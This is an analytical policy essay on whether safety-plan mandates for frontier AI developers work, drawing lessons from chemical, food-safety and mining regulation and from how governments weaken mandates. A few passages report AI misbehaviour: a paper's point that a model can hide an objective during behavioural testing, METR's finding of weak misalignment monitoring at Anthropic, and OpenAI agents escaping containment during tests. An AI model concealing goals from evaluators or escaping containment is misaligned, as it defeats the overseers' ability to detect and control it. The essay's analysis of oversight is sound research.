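A company could pass an audit even if its safety plan were inadequate. The weak plan described earlier, for example, has a biological threshold that counts only help to people with no scientific training. The company would pass if its records confirmed that it put its written questions to the model, added a filter when the model crossed the threshold, and got an executive's approval. Someone assessing adequacy would ask three questions that the audit doesn't cover: why the threshold ignores people with some training, whether better prompting would get more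 out of the model, and how easily a user could get round the filter.

Legislatures have good reasons to start with compliance. An auditor can work from the plan and the company's records, and two auditors should usually reach the same answer. The field has no settled standard for how safe a frontier model must be, so a finding that a plan is inadequate would depend heavily on who made it. A law that let auditors reject a plan as inadequate would also let them decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision the three states have left to developers.

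Compliance audits still require some judgment, however. An auditor of GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to decide what OpenAI's disputed clause meant, though a yearly audit might have led the company to clarify it sooner. Auditors may also hesitate to displease the developers that hire them, a problem financial auditing shares.

Judging adequacy is also hard for technical reasons. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests can't prove a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model without one.

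Seth and Sankarapu rank a verifier's access on five levels, from observing a model's outputs, through reading documents and examining parts of its internals, to full access and then access backed by a state. They define the "audit gap" as the difference between the level needed to verify a law's safety claims and the level outside verifiers routinely get. They put SB 53 in the worst of their three categories, which means that verifiers do not yet have the necessary access at scale. The rating involves considerable judgement, and the paper wrongly states that SB 53 dropped civil penalties. The paper also relies on the access that companies voluntarily gave in 2024 and 2025, and two of those companies have since expanded it.

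### Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners bank regulators station inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto publication. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

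Five days later METR published an assessment of adequacy, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

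METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An audit limited to compliance might have missed this, since Anthropic had kept its promise to publish a Risk Report. METR's conclusion is a reason to be cautious about the low-risk rating, because safety that depends on the models' limited capabilities weakens as the models improve.

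OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In early December the arrangement was only weeks old, so it was too soon to compare what the assessors see with what OpenAI publishes. The newsletter *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* objected that the remedies companies were proposing after the Hugging Face breach, including audits and embedded evaluators, did not address the engineering of test environments, where the failure had occurred. Whether assessors can examine those environments depends on the scope of their agreements.

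SB 53 doesn't require either company to keep these assessors. If Anthropic promised METR access in its legally required plan, the attorney general could sue the company for breaking that promise. Anthropic could avoid this by removing the promise from the plan before ending METR's access.

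## What plan mandates have achieved in other industries

SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, too short to measure whether it has made a catastrophe less likely. Governments have required plans from factories and food processors for much longer, and researchers can compare figures from those industries, such as pounds of chemicals released or numbers of people made ill. These figures are moderate evidence that plan mandates work. The improvements are clearest where officials could count the harm, and the food rules usually required a result as well as a plan.

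### Toxic chemicals in factories

In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that made factories plan how to reduce their toxic chemicals. Each plant had to review its production process and develop its own goals and procedures. The states did not prescribe the equipment or the size of the reduction, so the laws required little more than planning. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes at plants under these laws with changes at plants in other states.

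Plants under the planning laws cut their total releases, measured in pounds, by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to practise source reduction (changing a process so that it uses or creates less of a toxic chemical), which helps explain the fall in releases. A manager can order a better filter without studying the production line, but source reduction usually starts with asking why the plant needs the chemical at all, and the laws required that kind of review.

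Massachusetts has had a planning law, the Toxics Use Reduction Act, since 1989. During a later fight over reforming it, companies cited dramatic falls in pollution as proof of their own environmental awareness and argued for a more cooperative approach, as CommonWealth Beacon's *Chemical Reaction* reported. Figures from Massachusetts alone can't show whether the law or the companies' attitudes caused the falls. If attitudes had changed across the country and the laws had done nothing, plants in states without planning laws should have improved just as much, but Bennear's comparison between states showed that they didn't.

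Bennear's comparison still has weaknesses. States chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may have been tightening other environmental rules at the same time. Measuring releases in total pounds also counts a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen. And the plants reported their own releases to the federal Toxics Release Inventory. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower the releases that plants report, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. Even if actual releases stayed the same, a law could raise reported releases by making plants measure more carefully, or lower them by making plants nervous about what they report.

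### Hazard plans for chicken and juice

The Department of Agriculture phased in its planning rule for meat and poultry, known as Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), during the late 1990s. Two of the department's scientists, Michael Williams and Eric Ebel, later estimated that the rule had prevented about 190,000 cases of *Salmonella* poisoning from broiler chickens. They modeled illness before and after the change, without a comparison group. The share of contaminated chicken carcasses fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000, according to the NCC Washington Report (2012), an industry newsletter.

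Accounts of the study differ on which period the 190,000 covers. Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012) gives it as the total reduction for 1996 to 2000, while the NCC Washington Report gives it as the reduction in 2000 compared with 1995. Americans suffer about 1.4 million *Salmonella* infections a year, so a reduction of 190,000 in one year would be about 14% of all cases and ought to be visible in national figures. Spread over five years, it would be less than 3% a year and easy to miss.

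National hospital records do not show the improvement. Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009), in *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, examined 27,790 hospitalizations of Americans aged 65 or over between 1991 and 2004. They expected the rate to fall faster after the start of 1997, when the poultry testing began. Their estimates imply that it fell by 4% to 5% a year both before and after that date, and they found essentially no change in the trend (p = 0.92).

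Only two of the country's nine census divisions had a statistically significant change in trend, and the changes were in opposite directions. On the Pacific coast, a rate that had been flat began to fall by about 11% a year. In the East South Central division, which includes Alabama and Tennessee, the rate had been falling by 8% to 9% a year and stopped falling.

The rule may have reduced illness despite this null result. The study had no comparison group, so hospitalizations might have risen without the rule. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with a national decline after 1997 of 1% to about 7.5% a year. And the records cover *Salmonella* from every source. The department's inspection service has argued that an increase in illness from one food can hide a reduction from another, as WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness?*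 reported. Chicken plants probably produced cleaner meat, but it is uncertain how many illnesses this prevented.

Cleaner chicken can't be credited entirely to planning either, because the department introduced *Salmonella* tests and limits along with the plans. Williams and Ebel found that later improvements in infection rates were much smaller, presumably because the plans had been in place for some time. In July 2011 the government sought further gains by lowering the share of raw carcasses that could test positive from 20% to 7.5%, rather than relying on another round of planning.

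The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied the same kind of rule to fruit and vegetable juice. In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, Minor and Parrett (2017) used national illness data from 1998 to 2008 and a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in a group covered by a rule with the change in a group that isn't, to remove trends common to both. They found that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year linked to products containing juice.

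This is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it does not isolate the effect of planning either. The juice rule also required processors to reduce the most resistant pathogens 100,000-fold, according to an industry official quoted by Just Food. A processor that met this demanding outcome rule by pasteurizing its juice would have made the juice much safer, whatever the quality of its written plan.

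### Seafood plans and the threat of inspection

A planning rule for seafood took effect in December 1997. Alberini, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2005) studied compliance with it in *Was It Something I Ate?*, using 14,255 inspection records from 4,443 US plants up to June 2002. They had no compliance records from before the rule and did not measure its effect on illness.

Compliance improved slowly. In the first year, 65% of the plants that needed a plan had one, and by the first half of the fifth year 84% did. In 1998, 54% of inspections found at least one breach of the planning rules, either in the plan or in how the plant was carrying it out. In 2001, the fourth year of this compulsory scheme with government inspectors, 41% still did.

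The same inspectors also checked basic sanitation, such as clean water and clean work surfaces, which allowed Alberini and colleagues to compare the two kinds of rule. They estimated how likely each plant was to be inspected and tested whether this affected its compliance. Plants that faced a greater threat of inspection were significantly more likely to obey the sanitation rules. The effect on compliance with the planning rules was too small to distinguish from chance. Plants that complied with the planning rules were also no more likely to comply with the sanitation rules later, although the FDA had expected planning and sanitation to reinforce each other.

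One possible reason is that inspectors can see dirt more easily than bad planning. They had to judge whether each plant had identified the right hazards, and the FDA acknowledged that some inspectors and many processors were unfamiliar with the method. In 2001 the General Accounting Office, Congress's watchdog, complained that too many inspections consisted only of checking paperwork because the plant was not processing the relevant product that day.

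The FDA also used its inspectors poorly. The median gap between visits was about 500 days. Other things being equal, inspectors took 10% longer to return to a plant that had broken the planning rules, and 16% longer to return to one that had failed to write a required plan, when they should have gone back sooner. In the journal version of the study, Alberini, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2008) found some evidence that inspectors focused on riskier products, but still none that they focused on past offenders. The weak effect of inspections therefore partly reflects how the FDA ran them.

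### How a plan changes a firm, and how it fails to

Supporters of plan mandates expect them to make managers look for problems they would otherwise ignore and find fixes that are cheap or even save money. They also expect outsiders to compare the plans and press lagging companies to improve.

Bennear found that plants under planning laws did more source reduction, which supports the idea that planning makes managers look for problems and fix them. The study provides less evidence about pressure from outsiders. Plants across the country reported to the same federal register, so publishing release figures can't by itself explain why plants in the 14 states did better. Chicken, juice and seafood plants wrote their plans mainly for their own staff and government inspectors. Public comparison matters much more in AI, where the work of Zhu, SaferAI and The Midas Project depends on published frameworks.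 AI laws therefore rely heavily on outside pressure, the mechanism with the least support from these older outcome studies.

When plan mandates fail, the failure often begins inside the firm. In *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) studied 13 Australian mines belonging to two companies. They interviewed 151 managers and workers at the mines and 12 people in corporate management, and ranked the mines using injury figures and safety audits.

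At the mining company called "Minerals Inc" in the study, head office imposed the same safety standards and audits on every site, yet the worst of the five mines studied performed about twice as badly as the best. The gap was similar among the eight mines at "Coal Company", where head office had long left safety to each site and had only recently begun to impose common standards.

Several things went wrong between head office and the coalface:

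- **Workers distrusted managers.** At the low-ranked mines, some workers avoided reporting incidents because they feared punishment, which deprived the safety system of the information it needed.
- **Supervisors had divided loyalties.** The lowest level of managers worked alongside the crews they had come from, and many were reluctant to enforce rules against their friends.
- **Middle managers saw the system as paperwork.** Some let overdue safety actions pile up, partly because they considered production their real job.
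- **Production came first.** At one Coal Company mine, workers had to complete a written safety analysis before each new job. They said managers gave them no time for it and would be angry if they stopped to do it every time.

A mine like the last one can have an impressive safety system on paper while hardly anyone does the analysis it requires. An auditor might miss this by reading only the documents but would quickly learn of it by asking the crew, provided the crew trusted the auditor.

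The study explains how the same plan can produce different results, but it does not measure the effect of requiring plans. Gunningham and Sinclair deliberately chose both leading and lagging mines, so the gap between the best and worst does not show how much mines typically vary. Minerals Inc also set its own standards, which went further than the law. Australian mining became substantially safer from the 1990s, as companies adopted safety systems and two of the three mining jurisdictions made them compulsory. That improvement may not have lasted everywhere. According to Irwin Law's description of a later book on the industry's safety systems, coal mining could not sustain its earlier reductions in injuries and deaths.

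Making plans mandatory seems to help. Gunningham and Sinclair reviewed earlier research on environmental management systems, which companies usually adopt voluntarily, and found that some studies reported better results and others did not. They cite a 2006 assessment by Coglianese and Nash that mandatory versions of management-based regulation appeared to have the clearest and strongest effects. This gives some support to California's decision to back the companies' voluntary frameworks with a legal duty.

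### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that management-based regulation suits AI better than fixed rules. AI systems have many uses and many ways to fail, and both change quickly, so a regulator can't specify the right precautions in advance. They compare a duty to manage risk to a leash, which leaves room to move but only protects people if someone keeps hold of it. They cite the toxic chemical and juice studies as evidence that such rules can reduce risk, but warn that without continuing oversight, firms may just "go through the motions".

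Their argument covers AI in general, including self-driving cars, social media and software that sorts job applicants. One of their examples is a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian at night in Arizona in 2018. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have recommended more testing in the dark. Harm from many of these uses of AI is fairly frequent and can be counted, as in food processing, but catastrophic risk from frontier models is a harder case.

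As Coglianese and Lazer argue, planning rules are most useful where the government struggles to monitor results. But researchers can only show that a rule worked if someone measured the results. The available evidence therefore comes from cases where results are easier to measure, and there is less of it for the cases where planning should, in theory, be most useful.

Ten years without a frontier AI catastrophe would be only weak evidence that a plan mandate had reduced the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year without a mandate and 0.5% with one. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90% (0.99¹⁰) without the mandate and about 95% (0.995¹⁰) with it, even though the mandate halves the annual risk.

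A chicken plant can test carcasses every day and find out within weeks whether a change has worked. AI developers need a similar measure that reveals problems before anyone gets hurt. Containment failures are a plausible candidate, since OpenAI lost control of its agents dozens of times during testing, according to the California attorney general. A developer could track the number of failures per thousand test runs and see whether new safeguards reduce it. SB 53 doesn't require such a count, and its definition of a critical safety incident excludes most of these failures. Self-reported counts would also have the same problem as self-reported toxic releases, because a developer that monitored its tests more closely would find more failures and could look worse than a careless competitor.

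Bennear could compare states with and without planning laws. SB 53 applies at once to every developer that meets its thresholds and falls within California's reach, which leaves few similar companies outside the law, so future evaluators may have to rely on trends before and after 2026. Chui and colleagues found that hospitalizations fell after 1997, but they had been falling at the same pace before the new rule. Someone who looked only at the later years might have credited the rule for the decline. Company safety practices were likewise changing before SB 53 took effect.

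Illinois's yearly audits will be more frequent than the typical seafood inspection was, but the seafood results suggest that frequency is not enough. An auditor who only checks that a company has filed its test results is like an inspector who visits a plant when it isn't processing fish. The auditor would learn more by watching staff run a test or by rerunning a sample of tests. METR's staff at Anthropic are better placed to do this, though only with the company's agreement. Coglianese and Crum suggest that regulators could impose stricter duties, such as more frequent monitoring or official approval of the company's plan, where a system has caused trouble before. The FDA, by contrast, took longer to return to past offenders.

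A factory that uses less solvent saves money. Some AI precautions, such as securing model weights, also serve the developer's own interests, but delaying a release usually does not. If AI follows the older industries, plan mandates will do more to spread the precautions that serve developers' interests. For precautions that don't, the food rules suggest also requiring a specific result, as the juice rule did. No one yet knows how to write an equivalent of its 100,000-fold reduction for loss of control.

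**Capable firms and committed staff.** Frontier developers have an advantage here. The Global Seafood Alliance's *Effectiveness of the Seafood HACCP Alliance* noted that most seafood firms were small businesses without technical staff. They needed training before they could write a hazard plan. Large AI developers already had safety frameworks and employ many of the world's leading experts on the risks their systems pose, while the government is short of expertise.

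AI companies could still develop a gap like the one between a mine's head office and its crews. The people who write a safety plan are often not those who run the experiments, and a researcher hurrying to finish a model may see a required test much as the miners saw their safety cards. Gunningham and Sinclair's interviews suggest two warning signs, which are staff who believe reporting a problem will hurt them and managers who praise the safety process but allow no time for it. A published plan would show neither, so an auditor would need to speak privately with the staff who run the tests.

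## The ways a new government can weaken or strengthen a mandate

The planning rules for factories and food processors stayed in force long enough for researchers to look for their effects, but some mandates don't last that long. A new government has at least nine tools for weakening a mandate it dislikes, and it can use most of them to make a mandate stricter instead.

### Nine tools

| Tool | What it needs | How fast it works | Used to weaken | Used to tighten |
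|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke or issue an executive order | A president's or governor's signature | The same day | End an instruction to agencies | Tell agencies to write stricter rules |
| Rewrite an agency rule | A proposal, public comment, and reasons that can survive in court | Usually one to three years | Drop or postpone duties | Add duties |
| Amend or repeal a statute | Votes in both chambers, plus a signature or enough votes to override a veto | Months to years | Remove a duty | Require audits or raise fines |
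| Decline to enforce | A decision by an attorney general or agency head | At once, often without notice | Open no cases | No direct use; the opposite decision is to open more cases |
| Cut or add staff | Control of hiring or the budget | Weeks to cut, years to rebuild | Leave reports unread | Hire specialists |
| Change a definition | A new rule or statute, depending on where the definition is | As fast as that rule or statute | Raise a threshold so that it covers fewer companies | Lower the threshold |
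| Attach conditions to funds | Money the recipient wants, and legal authority | From the next grant or contract | Withhold grants from states with strict laws | Require contractors to have safety plans |
| Sue | A legal claim that a court will hear | Weeks for a temporary order, years for a final ruling | Ask a court to strike down the mandate | Ask a court to enforce or restore it |
| Preempt | A federal statute, or a federal rule that a statute supports | When the federal law takes effect | Set a ceiling on what states may require | Set a floor |

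How easily a new government can undo a duty depends on the kind of legal document that contains it. *Executive Orders*, a short legal guide, explains that a president may revoke an order from any earlier administration. A governor of California can't do the same to SB 53, because the legislature wrote its duties, thresholds and fines into a statute. New York's law is easier for a new governor to change because its AI office can make rules. One governor's appointees could add requirements for developers and the next governor's could remove them, and neither change would need a vote in the legislature.

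A government can weaken a duty without repealing it by changing definitions or dates. For example, the "general duty clause" of the US Clean Air Act requires plants to guard against chemical accidents. In September 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a rule stating that the clause is not an "applicable requirement" for operating permits, as National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026) reported. Plants must still obey the clause, but members of the public can no longer petition EPA to object to a permit that omits it, as they can for applicable requirements.

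EPA also kept one plan mandate but postponed its deadline. A 2024 rule required plants near water to submit plans for their worst possible spill of hazardous substances by June 1, 2027. In October 2026 EPA moved the deadline to June 1, 2030, according to National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026). GAO's *Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plans* records the official title, which describes the changes as made "to Reflect Administration Policy". The new deadline falls after the next presidential inauguration, so another government will decide whether any plant has to file.

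Preemption can also be partial. In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, the US Supreme Court held that federal law displaced claims that Monsanto had failed to warn people about glyphosate, a weedkiller. Three plaintiffs still took claims of defective design, fraud and negligence to trial in Missouri, where a jury rejected them in October 2026, as National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (2026) reported. Depending on its wording, a federal law that displaced SB 53's planning duties might similarly leave room for suits like California's against OpenAI.

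### Thirty years of the chemical accident rule

EPA's Risk Management Program, a safety-plan mandate, has remained in force through five changes of party in the White House. Plants that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances must write a risk management plan, submit it to EPA and renew it at least every five years.

Congress created the legal basis for the chemical-accident Risk Management Program (RMP) in 1990, under the first President Bush, and the Clinton administration issued the main rule in 1996. The rule required a formal analysis of what could go wrong in the most hazardous processes (Program 3). It also made the plans public, which raised security concerns. In 1999 Congress limited access to the part of each plan that describes how an accident would affect the surrounding area, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

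The reversals began after President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety in 2013. EPA published the resulting amendments on January 13, 2017, a week before President Trump's first inauguration. They required some plants to study safer technologies and, in some cases, to hire outside auditors. They also expanded public information and coordination with local emergency services. The new administration tried to postpone the amendments by 20 months, but a federal appeals court struck down the delay in 2018 in *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA*.

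The court's ruling did little to save the main provisions, because plants did not have to comply until 2021 or 2022 and EPA rescinded many of the provisions in December 2019. A later instalment of Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* identifies one exception among the principal changes, the duty to coordinate with emergency services, which took effect in March 2018.

President Biden ordered another review on his first day in office, which led to a new rule in March 2024. It restored much of the 2017 version and went further in places. The 2017 version had required certain plants to consider safer technology, and the 2024 rule also required some of them to adopt at least one practicable safeguard. Most of the new rule's deadlines fall on May 10, 2027.

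President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the regulatory record kept by the White House budget office, OMB. The chemical rule that came from the order stayed in force because EPA had issued it under the Clean Air Act. EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, and published its proposed changes eleven months later in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). In August 2026 the law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) that it expected a final version later that year. None seems to have appeared by early December, almost two years after the revocation.

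The table shows the main provisions in each version. The last column draws on National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) and Mondaq's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*.

| Provision | 1996 (Clinton) | 2017 (Obama) | 2019 (Trump) | 2024 (Biden) | 2026 proposal (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write, submit and renew a plan | Required | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
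| Hazard analysis for Program 3 processes | Required | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Study of safer technology | None | Added for three industries | Rescinded | Restored; some plants must also act on it | Only for new Program 3 processes |
| Outside audits | None; plants audit themselves | Added in some circumstances | Rescinded | Restored | Rescind, or limit to plants with two reportable accidents in five years |
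| Hazard information for the public | Plans public (Congress limited access in 1999) | Expanded | Expansion rescinded | Plants must answer requests | EPA's online tool replaces requests to plants |
| Coordination with emergency services | Basic | Expanded | Kept, with changes | Kept | Kept; changes to exercises and public warnings |
| Employee participation | Written plan | Kept | Kept | Expanded, with authority to stop work | Mostly back to a written plan, plus a yearly notice |
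| Explicit review of natural hazards | None | None | None | Added | Rescind |

The chemical mandate's basic duty to plan never changed, but every administration changed course on three additions to it: the study of safer technology, outside audits and wider access to information. In the terms used for AI laws, the mandate kept its legal force while its strictness rose and fell.

The law explains part of this pattern. The Clean Air Act directs EPA to require risk management plans, so an administration can't abolish them without Congress. The Act lets EPA decide whether to require extras such as outside audits. Cost probably matters too. Plants have had their basic plans for decades, so repeal would recover little of what they have spent, but they never had to pay for the main 2017 additions. This history doesn't show how much each factor matters, because the provisions with the strongest basis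 in the statute are also the oldest.

EPA justifies the 2026 proposal partly by citing a lack of specific data showing that the current standards reduce accidents. Such data could hardly exist for the 2024 additions, which plants need not follow until 2027. EPA also argues that the earlier rules were sufficient because reportable accidents fell 45%, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The decline is reasonable evidence that the earlier rules weren't failing, but it doesn't show whether outside audits would have prevented some of the remaining 81 accidents. EPA has firmer numbers for what companies would save, about $235 million to $242 million a year.

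Statutes can lose provisions in the same way. Scheffler (2024) studied the "ghosts" of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. Ghosts are major provisions that Congress or the courts later repealed or cut back, some before they took effect. He traces the losses partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that help a law pass also make it easier to dismantle. For example, delaying a duty's start date can soften opposition to a bill but give opponents time to remove the duty before anyone relies on it. Illinois's AI audits, which begin in 2028, have this weakness.

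### How long programmes, laws and orders last

Political scientists have separately measured the survival of federal programmes, statutes and executive orders. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked the federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. The political scientist Eric Patashnik, summarizing their result in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, said that a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years. The risk was higher when the party balance in Congress moved away from that of the Congress that created the programme.

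*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examines when Congress amends significant laws. It finds that laws written by strong, unified coalitions last longer than those written by diverse ones, because a unified coalition can protect its preferred policy from later change. Later political conditions and court decisions also affect the risk of amendment. By this reasoning, the three state AI laws start in a fairly good position, since one party controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers in each state. But a minority in the U.S. Senate can often block changes, so a state legislature may find it easier than Congress to amend earlier laws.

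Divided government has the opposite effect on executive orders. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied what makes presidents revoke them. The figures here come from Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, an unsigned set of study notes. Presidents revoked 25% of the orders issued between 1937 and 2013. The risk of revocation was 20% lower for orders issued under divided government and 30% lower for those that rested on a recent statute. It rose when a president from the other party held office. Thrower argues that presidents who face an opposing Congress write more moderate orders, which give successors less reason to object. A president writes an order alone, whereas a divided Congress has to bargain over a law's text, which may leave both sides wanting to reopen it.

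Scholars disagree somewhat about how much a change of party matters. James Pfiffner, a scholar of the presidency, found that the yearly average number of reversals "did not differ much" after the White House changed parties, according to George Mason University's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017). But yearly averages are a crude test because they can hide which orders a new president revokes and when. Thrower estimated the risk to each order while accounting for other influences.

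Recent revocations make the older averages less reassuring. *Between Two Fires*, a study of how long executive orders last, reports that George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's. In January and February 2025 alone, Trump revoked 91 of Biden's, according to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*. He revoked 67 of them, including Biden's 2023 order on AI, with a single order.

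**From a yearly rate to a chance of survival.** Let *h* be the chance that a programme ends or changes substantially in a given year. If *h* stays the same, the chance that it gets through *n* years untouched is

(1 − *h*)ⁿ

If *h* = 0.05, the upper figure from Berry, Burden and Howell, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If *h* = 0.04, the lower figure, the chance is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. The chance of surviving one four-year presidential term is between 81% and 85%.

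These numbers are only a rough guide for AI law. Many federal programmes pay benefits or provide services, so they have thousands of recipients who will defend them. A safety-plan mandate imposes costs on a few wealthy companies, and the public it protects may never notice the benefit. "Mutating" also covers changes in either direction. New York amended the RAISE Act three months after the governor signed it, so under a strict count the law did not survive one year.

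The formula applies the same risk to every year, but the risk is concentrated around elections. Suppose a law faces an invented risk of 2% in each of three quiet years and 14% in the year after a new government takes office. Its chance of surviving all four years is 0.98³ × 0.86, or about 81%, the same as with a steady 5% annual risk. But someone who used the 5% average to plan for the year after the election would badly underestimate the risk.

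A single federal statute could also displace all three state laws at once. If each law had a 60% chance of lasting ten years and their fates were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The shared risk of federal displacement makes the true figure lower. None of these calculations accounts for the possibility that officials stop enforcing a law that is still on the books.

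### When a reform creates its own defenders

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik argues that the struggle over a reform continues after it passes. The groups that lost will try again, and the coalition that won often breaks up. A reform lasts if it changes what powerful groups want, or if they invest so much in the new arrangements that they would lose a lot if it were reversed.

Patashnik's cases include airline deregulation and the 1986 tax reform. After Congress stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, new airlines entered the market, some old ones failed, and the survivors rebuilt their networks around free competition, which left few companies with reason to want the old system back. The 1986 reform cut tax rates and removed many special exemptions, but the groups that wanted exemptions remained intact, and Congress soon began granting new ones.

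Executive action can also have lasting effects, as *Persistent Unilateral Action* shows with a mathematical model of presidents and interest groups. In the model, a group too weak to win in Congress may gain strength from a friendly president's order, and that strength can reduce later opposition. The order may then outlast the president who signed it, even though a successor could legally revoke it at any time.

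The chemical accident rule shows how expected reversals can keep this process from starting. Companies had little reason to spend money on the 2017 additions while a hostile administration was reconsidering them, and without that spending they had nothing to lose from repeal. Similarly, lawyers writing in National Law Review now suggest that plants facing the postponed spill-plan requirement keep checking whether the rule covers them, but watch EPA's reconsideration before starting the more resource-intensive work. This is sensible for each plant, but it leaves fewer companies with a reason to defend the mandate.

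For AI, several developments would be evidence that a plan mandate is putting down roots:

- Developers make investments for the mandate that they can't easily recover, such as monitoring systems built to produce its reports.
- Auditors, insurers or large customers build their own business around the required plans.
- Covered companies oppose repeal even when no stricter law is on the table.
- After a legislature removes a duty, companies carry on doing what it required.

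Continuing to follow safety plans after a mandate's repeal would be the most convincing evidence of a developer's commitment, because it takes effort and the law no longer requires it. Public support for a mandate is harder to interpret. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it, but a company may back a mild law to prevent a harsher one, or because smaller competitors would find compliance harder. A company can also support a state's rule while preferring a single federal law that would replace it.

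There is little evidence so far that companies have invested in the mandate. The compliance documents that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote took few resources to produce and would take almost none to withdraw. Microsoft has already cut back to the legal minimum on at least one point, the frequency of its framework discussions. The outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI are a more substantial commitment, but the companies use them voluntarily, so they aren't evidence of investment in the mandate.

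Illinois's audits are the most likely source of new defenders of the mandate, because audit firms would hire staff and sell a yearly service that depends on the law. However, these firms will have little business to protect before 2028.

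## US federal policy from 2023 to the 2026 midterms

No federal law requires an AI developer to write a safety plan. Since 2023, presidents have dealt with frontier AI mainly through executive orders, and Congress has debated overriding the states' laws but has not passed one of its own.

### Biden's reporting duty and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require ongoing reports from developers of powerful general-purpose models. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model cause harm. Until the government published guidance on such tests, developers had to report the results of any that covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence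 over real events, or a model's ability to copy itself.

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California later adopted the 10²⁶ figure. The duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. It required reports but no safety plan, so it was not a safety-plan mandate.

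Commerce took more than ten months to propose a permanent rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule would have required developers to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months and then answer the bureau's questions, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The bureau did not finish the rule in the about four months before President Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025. He revoked Biden's order that day. A finished rule might have lasted longer, as the 2024 chemical accident rule did after Trump revoked the order behind it.

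Voluntary testing continued in a different form. Under Biden, the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a narrower remit focused on national security risks and voluntary work with industry. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported that by May 2026 the centre had begun signing agreements to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Officials could still examine a model if its developer agreed, but developers no longer had a general duty to report to them.

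### Attempts to displace state law

States could still write their own AI rules after Biden's order was revoked. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. States that enforced such laws would have lost federal funding, according to Butler's *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025). On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed the moratorium.

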